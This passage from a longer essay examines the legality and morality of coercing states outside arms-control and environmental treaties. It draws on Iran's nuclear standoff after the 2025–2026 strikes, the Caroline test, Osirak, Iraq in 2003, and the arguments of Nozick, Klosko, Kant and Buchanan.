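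Neither estimate gives much information about the enriched uranium. Much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan, and Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in early 2026 that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of it was intact. Destroying enrichment plants matters less when a country already has material that needs only a little more enrichment, since a few hundred centrifuges in an unknown building could finish enriching it.

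### From the strikes to the war of 2026

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety in June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 9 September the two sides agreed in Cairo how inspections would resume. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted, a step that Iran, Russia and China do not recognise. In November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

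In February 2026 correspondence included in the IAEA's report, Iran used the first strikes as its argument against inspection. It wrote that acts of aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". After satellite images showed vehicles moving near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, the agency asked to check the uranium there. Iran answered that the site had suffered illegal attacks.

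American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi advising on verification. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. According to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, President Trump and Prime Minister Netanyahu repeatedly named the destruction of Iran's nuclear programme as one of their main aims.

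The war went far beyond nuclear sites, and the IAEA could confirm only limited damage to those sites. Satellite images showed hits on the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Another strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the operating power reactor at Bushehr, where a direct hit could have released radioactive material over the Gulf.

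A ceasefire came in April, and in June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi expected his inspectors to return. The same day, Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The memorandum soon failed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil used to pass. The United States lifted its naval blockade of Iranian ports in June but reimposed it on 14 July, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026).

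### The missing uranium

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch, reports that 23 countries voted in favour, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

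Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that any "non-compliance" resulted from the attacks, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). That is true of the loss of access since June 2025, but the board's original finding concerned conduct from 2019 onwards and came a day before the attacks began.

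Little had changed by early December. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted the agency's confidential report of 13 November, in which it admitted that it did not know the new Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

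On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, repeated that no inspections would take place until the IAEA condemned the attacks. He called the refusal a wartime security measure, and Iran argues that inspection reports could help its attackers choose targets. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in the American newspaper The Jewish Press, answers that no clause of the NPT makes inspection depend on a political statement, and that openness would be Iran's best protection. The editorial is right about the treaty, but its claim about openness is harder to accept, since Iran was bombed in June 2025 while inspectors were working in the country, and again in 2026 while it was negotiating.

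Talks between the United States and Iran have stalled. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported on 1 December that Qatar was still trying to mediate. Trump said the same day that the United States no longer considered a deal necessary, according to Soha. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line". Zee News reported in October that Iran was considering a Russian offer to take custody of it.

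### Calls to leave the treaty

The bombing let Iranian opponents of the NPT argue that Israel, which had never joined the treaty, had bombed Iran, which had joined and accepted inspectors. According to *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board*, from the semi-official Iranian agency Mehr News, member of parliament Hossein Ali Haji Deligani said that the treaty offered Iran nothing but harm and that a withdrawal bill was ready and needed only the speaker's approval to reach the floor. In November, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, carried similar remarks by another senior member.

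Iran's parliament is unlikely to decide by itself to leave the NPT. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security commission, said that members would urgently pass a bill once the state's leadership had decided to withdraw, according to *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* on the Russian news site Vestnik Kavkaza. Baghaei has said that Iran will keep its treaty obligations as long as it is a member.

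Iran may gain more from threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty than from leaving it. Two bombing campaigns give it stronger grounds for withdrawing under Article X than North Korea had in 2003, but the United States and Israel might strike again during the required three months' notice. Staying in places little burden on Iran while it keeps inspectors out, and lets it claim that its enemies attacked a member in good standing. Jafar gave Saddam similar advice in 1981.

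NPT members held their five-yearly review conference in New York in April and May 2026, soon after the ceasefire. These conferences adopt a final document by consensus, so one delegation can block any criticism of its government. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a text over plans for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia rejected one over the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. Because the United States and Iran were both taking part, the 2026 conference was poorly suited to settling whether members may bomb one another's safeguarded plants.

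### The *Caroline* and the test of imminence

When a state strikes first and claims self-defence, lawyers judge the claim by a standard from 1841. In December 1837 the American steamer *Caroline* was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. A British force crossed the Niagara River, seized the ship at its American dock and burned it, and at least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its force had been proportionate. Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it. The Nuremberg tribunal applied the same test in 1946 when it rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall the Allies.

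Some lawyers think that Article 51 of the UN Charter rules out even pre-emptive force that meets the *Caroline* conditions, while others accept it. Very few accept preventive force.

None of the four attacks easily meets Webster's test, which requires a threat so immediate that it leaves no choice of means. Osirak had not started operating, and even by Israel's own figures a bomb was many months away. Syria's reactor was closer to operating but had no known plant to extract its plutonium. The June 2025 attack on Iran came a day before a scheduled inspection. In February 2026 the attackers had held indirect talks with Iran two days earlier, so they still had a choice of means.

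One of the two main answers from defenders of the strikes is to replace imminence with the idea of a last chance. On this view, a state may act when waiting would remove its ability to stop the threat, even if the feared attack is still distant, because a buried plant may soon be out of reach and a finished bomb would deter any later strike. This is a serious argument about nuclear weapons, but the chance to destroy a programme with little force ends years before anyone decides to use a bomb, and sooner for a weaker attacker. Israel, which could not reach Fordow, would gain a right to strike before the United States did. The same reasoning would have allowed Egypt to bomb Dimona in the 1960s.

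Another defence of Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 is that the two countries were already at war. Iran had supplied weapons to groups that attacked Israel, and had fired missiles at Israel directly in April and October 2024. If an armed conflict was under way, Israel did not need a new imminent attack to justify each strike, though necessity and proportionality would still apply. The United States told the Security Council that month that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. But the exchanges of 2024 had stopped months before, and most international lawyers who wrote about the June campaign, including Marko Milanovic, considered it unlawful.

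### Whether repeated strikes are changing the rule

The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for its 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor, but said nothing after its 2007 strike on Syria's. When Israel struck Iran in June 2025, the Council met but adopted nothing, while the G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The rule against such strikes seems to be weakening. This matters to any future regime, because a right to bomb dangerous programmes would apply whether or not the target had joined a treaty.

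Custom changes only when states act on a new rule and others accept it as law. The International Court of Justice made a similar point in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, noting that an unprecedented exception to the rule against intervening in other states' affairs might change custom if other states shared it in principle. The 2007 raid contributed almost nothing to such a change. Israel did not admit the attack, so it claimed no legal right that other governments could accept or reject. Syria, which denied having a reactor, also had reasons to keep quiet.

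Many governments, including China, Russia, Pakistan and most Arab states, objected to the 2025 strikes on Iran. The G7 leaders defended Israel in general terms but did not endorse a right to preventive war. The attackers spoke of self-defence, which suggests they still felt bound by the old rule. Because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, practice by a few powerful states could not displace it without a new norm that nearly all states accepted as equally binding.

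Enforcement of the rule against attacking nuclear facilities has weakened. The IAEA's General Conference declared in 1985 and 1990 that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, cited those resolutions on the first day of the 2025 strikes on Iran. But they cover only facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes", so an attacker can deny that they apply. Iran proposed a new resolution against such attacks in September 2025 and withdrew it after heavy American lobbying. For now, a state that has a Security Council veto, or an ally with one, risks little legal penalty for acting alone.

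### What wider comparisons show

In 2010 the American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared cases from 1941 to 2000 more systematically, to see what leads a state to attack a rival's nuclear programme or seriously consider it. Both were more likely when the two countries had recently fought, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were far apart. Attackers seem to choose targets by how threatening the government looks, so treaty membership offers little protection.

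The 2011 article *Attacking the Atom* found that attacks on nuclear facilities had sometimes delayed a programme, but that these successes would be hard to repeat against a country like Iran, which had many sites and had prepared for bombing.

| Attack | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allied sabotage and bombing, 1943–44 | Heavy-water plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway | Germany lost its main supply of heavy water and never had a working reactor, but its bomb project already had low priority |
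| Iran, September 1980 | Osirak | Slight damage, which Iraq repaired |
| Iraq, 1984–88 | Two unfinished power reactors at Bushehr | Work stopped until Russia took over; one reactor joined the grid in 2011 |
| American-led coalition, January–February 1991 | Iraq's known nuclear sites | Bombers missed much of the programme, and UN inspectors then found and dismantled it |

The 1991 air campaign against Iraq is the most useful comparison for Iran. American planners began the war with two nuclear targets on their list, and inspectors later identified more than twenty nuclear sites. Iraq's programme ended because its defeated government, under continuing sanctions, had to obey a Security Council order to admit inspectors with sweeping powers. Bombing helped to force Iraq to accept inspections but could not have replaced them. In Iran, bombing has so far made inspection harder.

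There are few cases, and each involved more than bombing. The attackers also chose targets they thought they could destroy, so the record probably makes air strikes look more effective than they are. Reiter observed in 2005 that Iraq, North Korea and Iran had all learned from Osirak to disperse and hide their facilities. Fordow, dug into a mountain, and the Isfahan plant that inspectors have never seen both fit his description.

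How long a strike delays a nuclear programme depends on what survives. Syria lost its only reactor and could not replace it. Iraq lost a reactor but kept its scientists and money, and had a stronger motive afterwards. Iran lost its known enrichment plants and many leading scientists, but it probably kept most of its uranium and has trained thousands of engineers. Its programme may be further from a bomb than it was in June 2025, but nobody outside Iran can check.

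States that never joined the NPT have seldom had their nuclear sites attacked. In the early 1960s American officials considered destroying China's programme before its first test and decided against it. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991 and missed. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but Pakistan could have retaliated against Indian reactors. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, through wars and crises, and neither has joined the treaty.

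## Whether a free rider may be coerced without its consent

The law leaves a regime's members plenty of room to pressure a state that has not joined, but whether they treat it justly is a moral question. Philosophers developed most of the relevant arguments for individuals and their governments, and some of those arguments change when applied to states.

A trade ban may count as coercion even though the members only refuse to buy. In a 1969 essay, the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a threat leaves its target worse off than it would be in the normal course of events, while an offer does not. By this test, members threaten a country when they ban its goods from a market it has had for decades. But a threat can be justified, as when a shopkeeper tells a thief to put the goods back or face the police. Whether the ban is wrong depends on whether the hold-out owes the members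 something or is wronging them.

### The right to refuse

The argument against coercion is short:

1. States are equals, so none has authority over another.
2. Forcing a state into a treaty it has refused means exercising authority over it.
3. Therefore no state, or group of states, may force another into a treaty.

Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, tied this argument to democracy. A right to refuse lets small states resist domination by large ones. Citizens of a democracy also have a say in international law mainly through their own government, so overriding its refusal deprives them of that say. Unlike the traditional doctrine, her version requires consent to be free, fair and informed, and only democratic states may rely on it, because a dictator's refusal gives his people no voice. India's refusal would therefore carry great weight, while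 North Korea's would carry none.

The best-known objection to requiring consent is that it lets any state veto the solution to a shared problem. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, used the example of a country whose factories pollute its neighbour. If cleaner factories would cost the polluter 6 and bring the neighbour 10, the two would together gain 4, but the polluter bears the whole cost and can refuse. A rule of consent therefore allows only changes that leave no state worse off, and blocks many others whose gains exceed their losses. The neighbour could in theory pay the polluter something between 6 and 10, but such bargains become harder as the number of states grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the first GATT, while 128 belonged to the WTO when it began in 1995, and the round of trade talks they launched in 2001 had stalled when Guzman wrote.

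He also thought the usual reasons for requiring consent were weaker than lawyers suppose. Consent does not guarantee compliance. Developing countries accepted the WTO's rules on patents and copyright as a condition of membership, but getting them to comply was difficult. Rules that many states ignore can still do good, as the ban on war crimes does if it prevents some of them. And people accept parliaments as legitimate even though they can pass laws by majority, without everyone's consent.

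The comparison with a parliament is the weakest part of Guzman's case. Citizens who lose a vote at home had the same vote as everyone else, but a hold-out state has no world legislature to vote in, and a majority of states need not represent a majority of people. For this reason, Besson denied that states are equal members of a larger democracy. Guzman did not propose a world legislature, which he considered utopian. He asked only that international organisations make bolder use of their power to issue non-binding recommendations, and that governments press reluctant states to follow them.

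His argument shows that the right to refuse has serious drawbacks, but not that members may override it. In the pollution example, a neighbour that could have paid the polluter but compels it instead keeps the whole gain of 10 and leaves the polluter with the loss of 6.

Still, the right to refuse a treaty does not protect a state from all the effects of other states' agreements. OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, raises prices for countries that never agreed to it, and as Guzman noted, the rule of consent does not protect them. Members of a treaty are also free to stop buying goods from a state that refuses to join. Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, drew on John Locke's idea of a social contract to defend actual consent as a source of legitimacy for much of international law. He argued, however, that governments do not need consent to enforce peremptory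 norms, as long as they keep the list of those norms narrow.

### The debt for benefits received

In 1955 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested that people can owe one another cooperation without having promised it. When several people limit their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, he wrote, they "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". The American philosopher John Rawls developed the idea in 1964 as a duty of fair play, and added that the enterprise must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits. A regime's members could apply it to a hold-out like this:

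1. The members restrain themselves under common rules, at some cost.
2. The outsider benefits from their restraint.
3. Whoever benefits from others' restraint owes them similar restraint.
4. The outsider therefore owes its share, and the members may demand it.

Nozick attacked the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined 364 neighbours who set up a public-address system and take turns to entertain the street for a day. They put one more resident's name on the list, and for 138 days he enjoys the programmes from his window. Nozick denied that the resident must give up a day when his turn comes. He may have liked every broadcast and still think them worth less than a day of his life, and nobody asked whether he wanted them. Nozick concluded that people cannot hand out benefits and then demand something in return. The ozone layer's protection is a benefit of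 this sort, since no country can refuse it.

Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, replied that people can owe a share towards some benefits they did not choose to receive. A guest who eats at a potluck supper without bringing a dish clearly does wrong, but the guest chose to come, whereas people receive national defence or clean air whatever they choose. On Klosko's account, such a good must be worth the burden it places on them, it must be indispensable to a satisfactory life, and the scheme must divide its benefits and burdens fairly. Nozick's resident owes nothing because street entertainment is dispensable, but the ozone layer and protection from invasion are indispensable.

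Other philosophers, including A. John Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green, have answered that if the good is so important, the idea of a debt adds nothing. On their reading, Klosko's examples depend on a natural duty to help provide what people badly need, whether or not the helper benefits. Keohane (1989) similarly held that all governments have a moral obligation to support institutions that supply global public goods.

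Klosko responded by varying the example. A community's defence scheme protects Anne but not Ben, who lives outside it, and Carl lives in another country with its own scheme. If Anne and Ben both contribute nothing, the community has a much stronger complaint against Anne. Carl owes his share to the people who defend him. A general duty to help others does not explain these differences. Duties to help also tend to lapse when they require a large sacrifice. Most people would condemn someone who let a man drown in a swimming pool to save a pair of shoes, but not someone who refused to enter a building that was about to collapse to rescue someone.

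The two views are closer on global goods than this suggests. The ozone layer protects every country, so every hold-out is in Anne's position. But it still matters how much a state must give up. Changing the refrigerant in a country's fridges, with financial help, is close to ruining a pair of shoes. Giving up a nuclear deterrent beside a nuclear-armed rival looks more like entering the building.

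*The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law* (2011) avoids Nozick's objection in another way. It keeps the condition that the benefits must be accepted, and argues that states can accept the benefits of international law and that those that do have a duty to obey it. A government that relies on settled borders and safe embassies has surely accepted some of these benefits. It is harder to say when a government has accepted the benefit of an ozone layer, so this version of the principle supports a general duty to obey the law better than a duty to join a particular treaty.

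Even if a free rider owes the others a share of the burden, that does not settle how they may collect it. Neighbours may stop inviting a guest who never brings a dish, but they may not break into her kitchen. The ten-state example gives a rough idea of how large a penalty fair play can justify. When nine states restrain themselves, the tenth is better off by 5 if it stays out, so a penalty slightly above 5 would bring it in. That is less than the 6 each member gives up by restraining itself. Now suppose that staying out also brings the state a private benefit of 4. The penalty would then have to exceed 9, which is one and a half times the share the state failed to contribute. Fair play cannot justify that, because Klosko asks each person only for burdens comparable to everyone else's. The argument therefore cannot justify penalties large enough to bring in the states that want the forbidden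 activity most.

### Danger to others

A free rider fails to help. A state whose factories, laboratories or weapons endanger people abroad is doing something to them, and the case for stopping it needs no treaty:

1. No state may expose people elsewhere to a serious danger without their agreement.
2. The hold-out's activity exposes them to such a danger.
3. People may stop whoever endangers them, if they do no more than is necessary and proportionate.
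4. Other states may therefore stop the activity, whether or not the hold-out has joined anything.

Consent still matters here, but it is the consent of the people at risk.

Almost everything endangers someone, including cars, power stations and old refrigerators. States could therefore stop one another from doing nearly anything if any risk justified coercion, but they would often act too late if they had to wait until harm was certain. Nozick proposed a middle course, in which people may forbid an activity that only might harm them but must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a serious disadvantage. His example was an epileptic forbidden to drive. The man might never have hit anybody, and he loses something that most people do and depend on, so those whom the ban makes safer must compensate him. They owe him only enough to cover the disadvantage, such as the extra cost of taxis over a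 car of his own. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on other people, because ordinary life doesn't depend on it.

Compensation can reward the wrong people, as the Multilateral Fund did when countries acquired factories to claim more from it. A government might even start a dangerous project to be paid to stop it. Nozick's rule reduces this problem because it requires compensation only for ordinary activities, and only for the disadvantage a ban causes. The problem remains, though, because refrigeration is an ordinary activity and a new factory looks much like an old one. Members may also buy out a lethal project because paying is safer than fighting, but they would be acting out of prudence and would not owe the money.

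Nozick also argued that others may not forbid an activity that will harm nobody unless the person doing it later decides to do wrong, except where it is already part of a plan to do that wrong. A bomb in storage fits this description, at least if one ignores accidents and false alarms. A virus that might escape from a laboratory does not, because it can kill without any further decision. The best reply to Nozick is the last-chance argument for preventive strikes, but it would justify far too many attacks. People deciding whether to strike also rely on guesses, as the conflicting estimates of Osirak's plutonium output showed.

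### Kant's exception for states

Immanuel Kant might seem a natural ally of coercion, because he thought people could force one another to live under common laws. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People who live side by side without common laws have no security, since each is the judge in his own case.
2. Anyone who insists on staying in that condition wrongs his neighbours, even if he has never attacked them.
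3. They may therefore require him to accept common laws with them or to move away.

Kant described states as living in a lawless condition with one another, but he denied that they may force one another out of it. He argued that because a state already has a lawful constitution at home, others have no right to force it under a wider one. Coercing a state puts at risk rights that its citizens already have, whereas coercing a lone individual gives him rights he lacked. Kant recommended a league that states would join freely, and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he added that they could dissolve it at any time.

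The risk that citizens would lose the rights their constitution and courts secure is a strong reason against conquering or absorbing a state. It is a weaker reason against making the state accept a treaty on refrigerants, which would leave its constitution and courts unchanged. It also gives little protection to a government whose citizens have no secure rights to lose. A state also cannot move away, unlike the individual in Kant's argument.

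Buchanan (2004), in *Justice, Legitimacy and Self-Determination*, rejected the idea behind the exception, that international law gets its legitimacy from the agreement of states. He started instead from the natural duty of justice, each person's limited duty to help ensure that everyone can rely on institutions that protect basic rights. If some rights are safe only under an international institution, a government that refuses to take part is keeping people from protection that others owe them, so its refusal cannot be decisive.

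A Kantian can accept the duty and still ask who may enforce it. Within a state, a police officer acts for a public authority that stands above both sides of a dispute. Between states, the enforcer is usually one of the sides, so the hold-out would be exchanging lawlessness for rule by its rivals. Buchanan did not want a majority of states to decide either, and wanted the system to become democratic in some other way. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether any existing institution is fit to coerce a hold-out.

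In the meantime, Kant allowed states in his later book to act against a neighbour's preparations for war. He also allowed them to combine against an "unjust enemy", a state whose declared policy would make peace impossible if every state adopted it. His example was a state that breaks public treaties. The others may take away such a state's power to do harm, but they may not divide its land among themselves. A state that openly refuses to join a regime and keeps its promises is not an unjust enemy.

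### Refusing a bad offer

A state may also turn down a treaty because the terms are bad. Rawls applied fair play only to just schemes, and Klosko asks for a fair division of burdens. If a treaty gives one state heavier duties than others in the same position, without good reason, that state is not a free rider for refusing, and the members have no fair-play obligation to enforce against it. The members therefore have to be able to show that their terms were fair before they judge a state for refusing them.

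Any hold-out can call the terms unfair, and governments agree on no common standard of fairness. There are more specific tests, though. One can ask whether states in similar positions have similar duties, whether differences in duties follow wealth and past damage or simply power, whether the outsider had any say in the drafting, and whether the members would accept the terms in its place. Even if the treaty is unfair, the hold-out still owes whatever a fair one would have asked of it. A fishing state that rejects its quota, for example, must still limit its catch while it disputes the number.

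An offer can be unfair because of what happens to those who decline it. Guzman observed that governments often win agreement by removing the option of carrying on as before. Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 12 miles from its coast, then 50 miles in 1972 and 200 in 1975, despite British protests and a ruling by the International Court of Justice. By 1982, 55 states claimed 200-mile economic zones, and that year's law of the sea convention accepted such zones, although Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed them. When the WTO replaced the old trading system in 1995, developing countries that disliked its patent rules had to accept them or remain outside the system. Guzman admitted that this tactic can feel like a thief's offer of "your money or your life", and he did not try to say when hard bargaining becomes robbery.

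A penalty seems easier to justify when it is connected to the burden that the state refused. Banning refrigerants from a country that will not limit them keeps its exports from undermining the members' own limits, whereas banning its textiles or coffee only exploits its dependence on its customers, and so needs a better reason. By this test, Nordhaus's tariff on all of an outsider's goods is harder to defend than the Montreal Protocol's ban.

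### Which pressure each argument allows

All of the arguments justify withholding help that members do not owe. They differ little on force, which none of them justifies merely because a state stayed out of the regime. The main disagreement is over general sanctions.

| Argument | Refusing help and supplies | Banning trade in the regulated goods | Sanctions on the wider economy | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
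| Consent | Yes | Yes, unless members have promised the trade | Not as a way to make the state join | Only in self-defence |
| Fair play | Yes | Yes, up to the value of the unpaid share | Seldom, because they usually cost more than the share | No |
| Danger to others | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the danger is serious and milder steps have failed | As a last resort |
| Kant | Yes | Yes | Not as a way to make the state join | Against a threatened attack or an unjust enemy |
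| Natural duty of justice | Yes | Yes | If a legitimate institution decides on them and the cost is moderate | Only to protect basic rights |

The entries in the table assume that the offer to the hold-out was fair. If it was not, fair play permits members only to withhold help they never owed. The row on danger hardly changes, because the people downwind of a hazard did not write the unfair terms.

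### A poor state and its refrigerants

A country of ten million people that cannot afford substitutes for CFCs would consume 3,000 tonnes a year if it used the maximum of 0.3 kg a person that the Montreal Protocol allowed countries seeking aid. That amount would do noticeable harm only when combined with many other countries' use. The country benefits from an intact ozone layer, so on Klosko's account it owes something. But rich countries had done most of the damage, and a treaty that demanded the same contribution from every country to repair it would fail his test of fairness.

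Refrigeration is as ordinary an activity as driving, so Nozick's rule applies. If the substitute costs five times as much as the old chemical, as some did in the late 1980s, the members owe the country four fifths of the new bill. The Multilateral Fund's "agreed incremental costs" come close to this formula, although its founders were settling a negotiation, not applying Nozick. If the country rejects such an offer, members may stop trading the chemicals with it, but harsher measures seem hard to justify.

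### A state that may not join

An outsider that members refuse to admit, as happened to Taiwan, has not withheld its consent, so a penalty meant to obtain that consent has no purpose. Fairness still requires the outsider to do its share, since it benefits too, and it can do so by keeping to the limits. Once it does, the members have no further claim on it. If it ignores the limits, members may treat it like any other hold-out, because being excluded does not entitle it to damage the ozone layer.

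The members are more open to criticism in this case than in the others. They are asking a government to obey rules it had no chance to help write, usually without giving it a share of the treaty's funds. They owe it at least a hearing, the technical information that members receive, and a procedure for proving that it complies.

### India and the bomb

India is a poor example of a free rider. A free rider wants the treaty to exist and others to obey it. Guzman thought that some states outside the NPT may have preferred no treaty to joining one, and that the security gained from having the bomb outweighed what membership offered. India benefits when other countries stay non-nuclear, but China already had the bomb when governments negotiated the treaty, so the treaty did not remove the danger that worried India most. India's complaint about a permanent division between five nuclear-armed states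 and the rest is also the sort that counts under Klosko's test of fairness.

The argument from consent also supports India, and Besson's version supports it more strongly than it supports most states, because India is a democracy where governments of different parties have maintained the same refusal. Kant's reason also applies, since India has a working constitution.

The remaining ground for coercing India is the danger its weapons pose to others. They could kill millions of Pakistanis and Chinese, and a war in the region could harm countries far away. But if such danger makes India's arsenal wrong, the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers are wrong too, and the American and Russian ones are each more than ten times larger. Those governments can still be right that another arsenal makes the world more dangerous, but they cannot easily demand that India bear the whole burden of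 reducing the risk. If defending oneself is an ordinary activity for a state, Nozick's rule would have required them to offset the disadvantage to India of going without nuclear weapons, perhaps with a firm promise to defend it against China, which none of them gave.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could refuse to sell India reactors and uranium, as they did for decades, because they owed it no nuclear trade. They had weaker grounds for cutting its access to development loans, and no grounds for attacking its plants. They could also insist that India meet duties that don't depend on any treaty, such as guarding nuclear material and keeping it from smugglers.

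### A state that could kill millions abroad

Suppose a government that has joined none of the relevant treaties is studying a highly contagious virus in a laboratory with poor safety. It intends no harm and hopes to make a vaccine, but an accident could kill five million people in other countries.

Lack of consent is a much weaker defence here. A state's right to refuse duties is a right to govern its own people, and it doesn't permit the state to risk the lives of others. The government is not free-riding, and fairness does not excuse it. If the members run equally careless laboratories, it may call them hypocrites, but their carelessness would be a second danger to stop, not a reason to tolerate the first. Nozick's limit on forbidding weapons doesn't protect the project either, because the accident needs no further wrongful decision.

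The members may demand inspection, refuse to supply equipment, and impose sanctions if the government ignores them. They should also offer to pay for better containment or share the vaccine, since protecting people from disease is an ordinary thing for a state to do. A government building the virus as a weapon would have no claim to this help.

The use of force needs a separate calculation. If an escape would kill 5 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the laboratory causes an average of 5,000 deaths a year. If bombing it carried a 1 in 100 chance of releasing the virus, the raid would cause an average of 50,000 deaths at once, besides those the bombs killed. The raid would have to stop the work for more than ten years to save lives on balance, and it would fail to do so if the government resumed the work at a hidden site before then. With a higher chance of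 escape, or a safer way to destroy the samples, the answer could change. Members who believe it has changed would need evidence that also convinces governments with no quarrel with the hold-out.

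## Who may authorise coercion, and how errors are limited

The choice between bombing a careless laboratory and only cutting off its supplies depends on facts that are usually disputed. The hold-out state will deny the danger, and the governments that want to act may be mistaken about it or exaggerate it. Whoever authorises coercion therefore has to judge evidence as well as law.

### How often a suspicion is wrong

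Suppose 1 in 10 suspected states has a dangerous programme, and an intelligence service detects 80% of the real programmes but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless states. In 1,000 such cases, the service would flag 80 of the 100 states with a programme and 90 of the 900 without one. Only 80 of the 170 flagged states, or 47%, would have a programme.

The service would still be right in 89% of all cases, but most of its alarms would be false because far more states are harmless. If only 1 suspected state in 100 had a programme, 7% of the flagged states would have one. If half of the suspected states had one, 89% of the flagged states would.

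A second check of the same quality would confirm 64 of the 80 real programmes that the first check detected and only 9 of the 90 false alarms, so 88% of the states that failed both checks would have a real programme. But 36 of the 100 real programmes would now go undetected. The checks must be independent, because two agencies that rely on the same informant will make the same mistake.

The certainty members need depends on what they plan to do. Suppose a raid kills 1,000 people whether or not the target is guilty, and destroying a real programme saves 2,000 on average, allowing for the chance that nobody would ever have used the weapon. Raiding all 170 flagged states would kill 170,000 people to save 160,000. Raiding only the 73 that failed both checks would kill 73,000 to save 128,000. An inspection does little harm by comparison, and members can lift a mistaken trade ban, so a 47% chance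 that a state is guilty may justify either.

### Iraq, 2003

In 2003 Iraq belonged to the NPT but not to the Chemical Weapons Convention. This made little legal difference, because the Security Council had forbidden Iraq to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons since 1991. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned the next month. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented evidence to the Council, including a claim about mobile biological laboratories that came mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany.

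The inspectors found no such weapons programmes. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA had seen no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents describing an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. The United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a resolution to authorise war, and the invasion began on 20 March. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles.

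If the second check in the example above were an inspection, 16 of the 80 real programmes and 81 of the 90 harmless states would pass it, so a clean result would lower the chance of guilt from 47% to about 16%. But a government that began 90% sure of guilt would be 99% sure after the intelligence report and still 94% sure after the clean inspection. American officials had reasons to begin with strong suspicions of Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s. A government with such suspicions can follow the evidence honestly and still go to war over weapons that don't exist, which is a strong reason to have someone other than the accuser decide.

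### A standard for international authority

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test for such a judge in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning that it may make rules and penalise violations, and that those subject to the rules have a moral reason to comply even with rules they dislike. The test does not require an institution to be fully just, because governments disagree about what justice requires, and because refusing to support any unjust institution would leave no institutions through which to make the world fairer.

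They also deny that state consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. Many consenting governments are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak democracy may join the WTO only because it can't afford to stay out. But they presume an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights.

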